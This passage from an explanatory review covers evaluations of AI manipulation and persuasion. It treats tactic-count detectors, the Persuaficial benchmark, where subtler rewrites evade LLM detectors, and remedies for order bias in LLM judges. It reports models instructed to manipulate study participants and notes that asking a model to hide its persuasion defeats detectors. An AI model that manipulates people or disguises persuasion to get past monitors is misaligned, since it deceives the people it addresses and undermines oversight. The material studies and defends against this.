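Experts then labelled a small part of the harder set. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with lay people. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had captured a more stable idea of the cues than lay people had. The comparison favours the model, but 0.15 is very low and suggests that even experts and a carefully instructed model often label borderline cases differently.

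### Why more tactics need not mean more influence

The cue counts were a poor guide to whether the model succeeded. In the policy experiments, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but the share of participants who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. The same instructions made a significant difference in health and for one of the two belief measures in finance, where the researchers did not count cues.

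Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in belief, while those with maligning or doubt about the environment tended to produce more. No individual cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, so they don't show that appeals to guilt reduced belief change. The model may have used them more when a participant was already resisting.

A detector that counts tactics therefore can't show from a high score that a text changes minds, or from a low score that it is harmless. When Gemini had only a goal, about 91% of its replies contained none of the eight cues, yet it changed participants' minds on policy much more often than the cards did. Good arguments probably explain part of this effect, and the choice and arrangement of facts, which the detector didn't look for, may explain another part.

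Tactic counts are still useful if the aim is to stop a model from trying to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. Google DeepMind bases its model testing on these evaluations. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Detecting subtle persuasion

Counting tactics works best when the tactics are visible. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a writer hides them. Their benchmark, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four language models rewrote persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and the Change My View forum to paraphrase them, make their persuasion subtler or make it stronger. The models also wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries.

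Four models then judged whether each text was persuasive, without any examples to learn from. These are their F1 scores for the English texts based on news articles:

| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74% | 70% | 40% | 81% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 72% | 46% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 76% | 65% | 82% | 86% |
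| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 75% | 65% | 80% | 81% |

Across all the English material, the detectors' scores were about 20% lower for the subtler texts than for the human-written ones. When the model wrote without constraints, the detectors caught its persuasion more easily than human persuasion, probably because it used more obvious persuasive language. The subtler versions contained more plain statements and more uses of "might".

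Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that called every text persuasive would score 67%. By this measure, none of the four detectors did better than guessing on the subtler texts. They scored between 62% and 67% on the human-written forum replies, perhaps because even unsuccessful replies on Change My View try to persuade. Newer models would probably do better, since all four detectors are several generations old.

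The researchers told the models to keep the content and meaning when rewriting, so the drop mainly reflects changes in wording, not in the selection of content. They didn't measure order, and the passages averaged only about 80 words, which leaves little room to bury a fact. But anyone who wants to avoid a detector can easily ask a model to "make the persuasion harder to detect".

Honest writing also persuades, so even a perfect detector of persuasion would not distinguish manipulative text from honest text. The labels in Persuaficial don't record whether a passage's conclusion was justified.

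### Judging several orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, recommends accepting a verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie if it isn't. This rule would have turned 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in *BayesJudge* into ties. It keeps an evaluator from thinking the judge prefers a text's content when it only prefers whichever text comes second, but it doesn't reveal which text is better. Developers can also train a judge by rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders.

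Averaging ratings across different orders of the claims within a text can hide the effect of the arrangement, which is what the evaluator is trying to judge. If a model rates how misleading the plant version is and then rates several reshuffled copies, the average doesn't describe the plant version. Averaging makes sense for questions whose answer shouldn't depend on order, such as how well the four claims support the conclusion that the plant was to blame.

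Telling the judge to ignore order would take less work, and the overview recommends that too, but the closest evidence is discouraging. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested models with an image and a description that contradicted it. When the models were told to trust the image, the order effect was between 89% and 145% of its original size, so in some cases order mattered more than before.

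Instructions can also make a judge look better only because it answers less often. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the models saw only context that was true but out of scope, the share of misled answers fell from 29% to 15%. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, and abstentions rose from 12% to 78%. The instructions called for abstaining in this case, but a judge of persuasive text that responded the same way would leave most other texts undecided while approving fewer misleading ones.

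### Asking for the implied conclusion first

An evaluator could ask the judge to write down what a text leads readers to believe before deciding whether the text is misleading. The judge would then have a specific conclusion to test, and a person could check whether the judge had identified the right one. No published study appears to have measured how much this improves judgements of arrangement.

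Models can recognise that a context doesn't apply to a question and still be misled by it. In a separate test on 200 of the MisleadQA questions, the models recognised 62% of the out-of-scope contexts as not applying. They were misled by 20% of the contexts they had recognised, compared with 66% of those they had judged applicable.

Zhang and colleagues found an even wider gap. Qwen3.8 27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on which one it believed. The same swap reversed every choice GPT-6 Sol made. Asking for the implied conclusion may therefore help some judges a lot and others not at all. Both studies asked the two questions in separate requests, and a judge that can see its earlier answer may be more consistent.

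### Using separate judges for facts and net impression

One way to deal with a judge's exposure to the arrangement is to divide the work between two judges:

1. An *impression judge* reads the text as published and states what a reader would conclude and how strongly the text suggests it.
2. An *evidence judge* never sees the text. It receives the conclusion and the list of claims, in several random orders, and rates how well the claims support it.
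3. The evaluator compares the two ratings.

In an invented example, the impression judge might give the plant version 80 out of 100 for how strongly it suggests the plant is guilty, and the evidence judge might give it 20 for how well the evidence supports that conclusion. The gap of 60 would be a reason to look more closely. The restaurant version might score 80 for impression and 70 for evidence, a gap of only 10.

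This design relies on the impression judge being susceptible to order, so it works only if order affects the judge as it affects readers. The safest impression judge would be a panel of human readers. The evidence judge could be a model, since the support for a conclusion doesn't depend on who is reading. Averaging the model's ratings over random orders would reduce any effect of order.

Nobody appears to have tested this division of labour on persuasive text. Its weakest point is probably the evidence judge, which has to weigh incomplete evidence instead of looking up a fact. In the Liverpool experiments, a reviewing model given the original posts still accepted most of the rumours. Splitting the task also helps little if both judges lack the same knowledge. For example, if neither knows that a shared meal is strong evidence in an outbreak, they may agree that the plant is the likely cause.

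### Giving the judge the omitted facts

Of the four remedies, supplying missing facts has the best measured results. When Wang and colleagues added the correct context to one that was true but out of scope, the share of misled answers fell from 29% to about 1%. When they added it to a false context, the share fell from 75% to 21%, averaged over both orders. The misleading statement stayed the same, so the improvement comes from changing the selection of facts.

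The missing facts in a persuasive text will rarely help this much. MisleadQA's correct context contains the answer, whereas the fact that all 30 residents ate at one restaurant is only evidence. Someone also has to find the missing facts, and the systems that look for them still make many mistakes. An evaluator who supplies the facts could introduce a slant by choosing only those that hurt the writer's case.

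This remedy adds nothing to the plant version, because the text already includes all four known facts. The judge would need those facts in a neutral form, such as a randomly ordered list beside the article. The annotators who checked the JANUS summaries worked roughly this way. A judge of published text could get the list from a claim-level checker.
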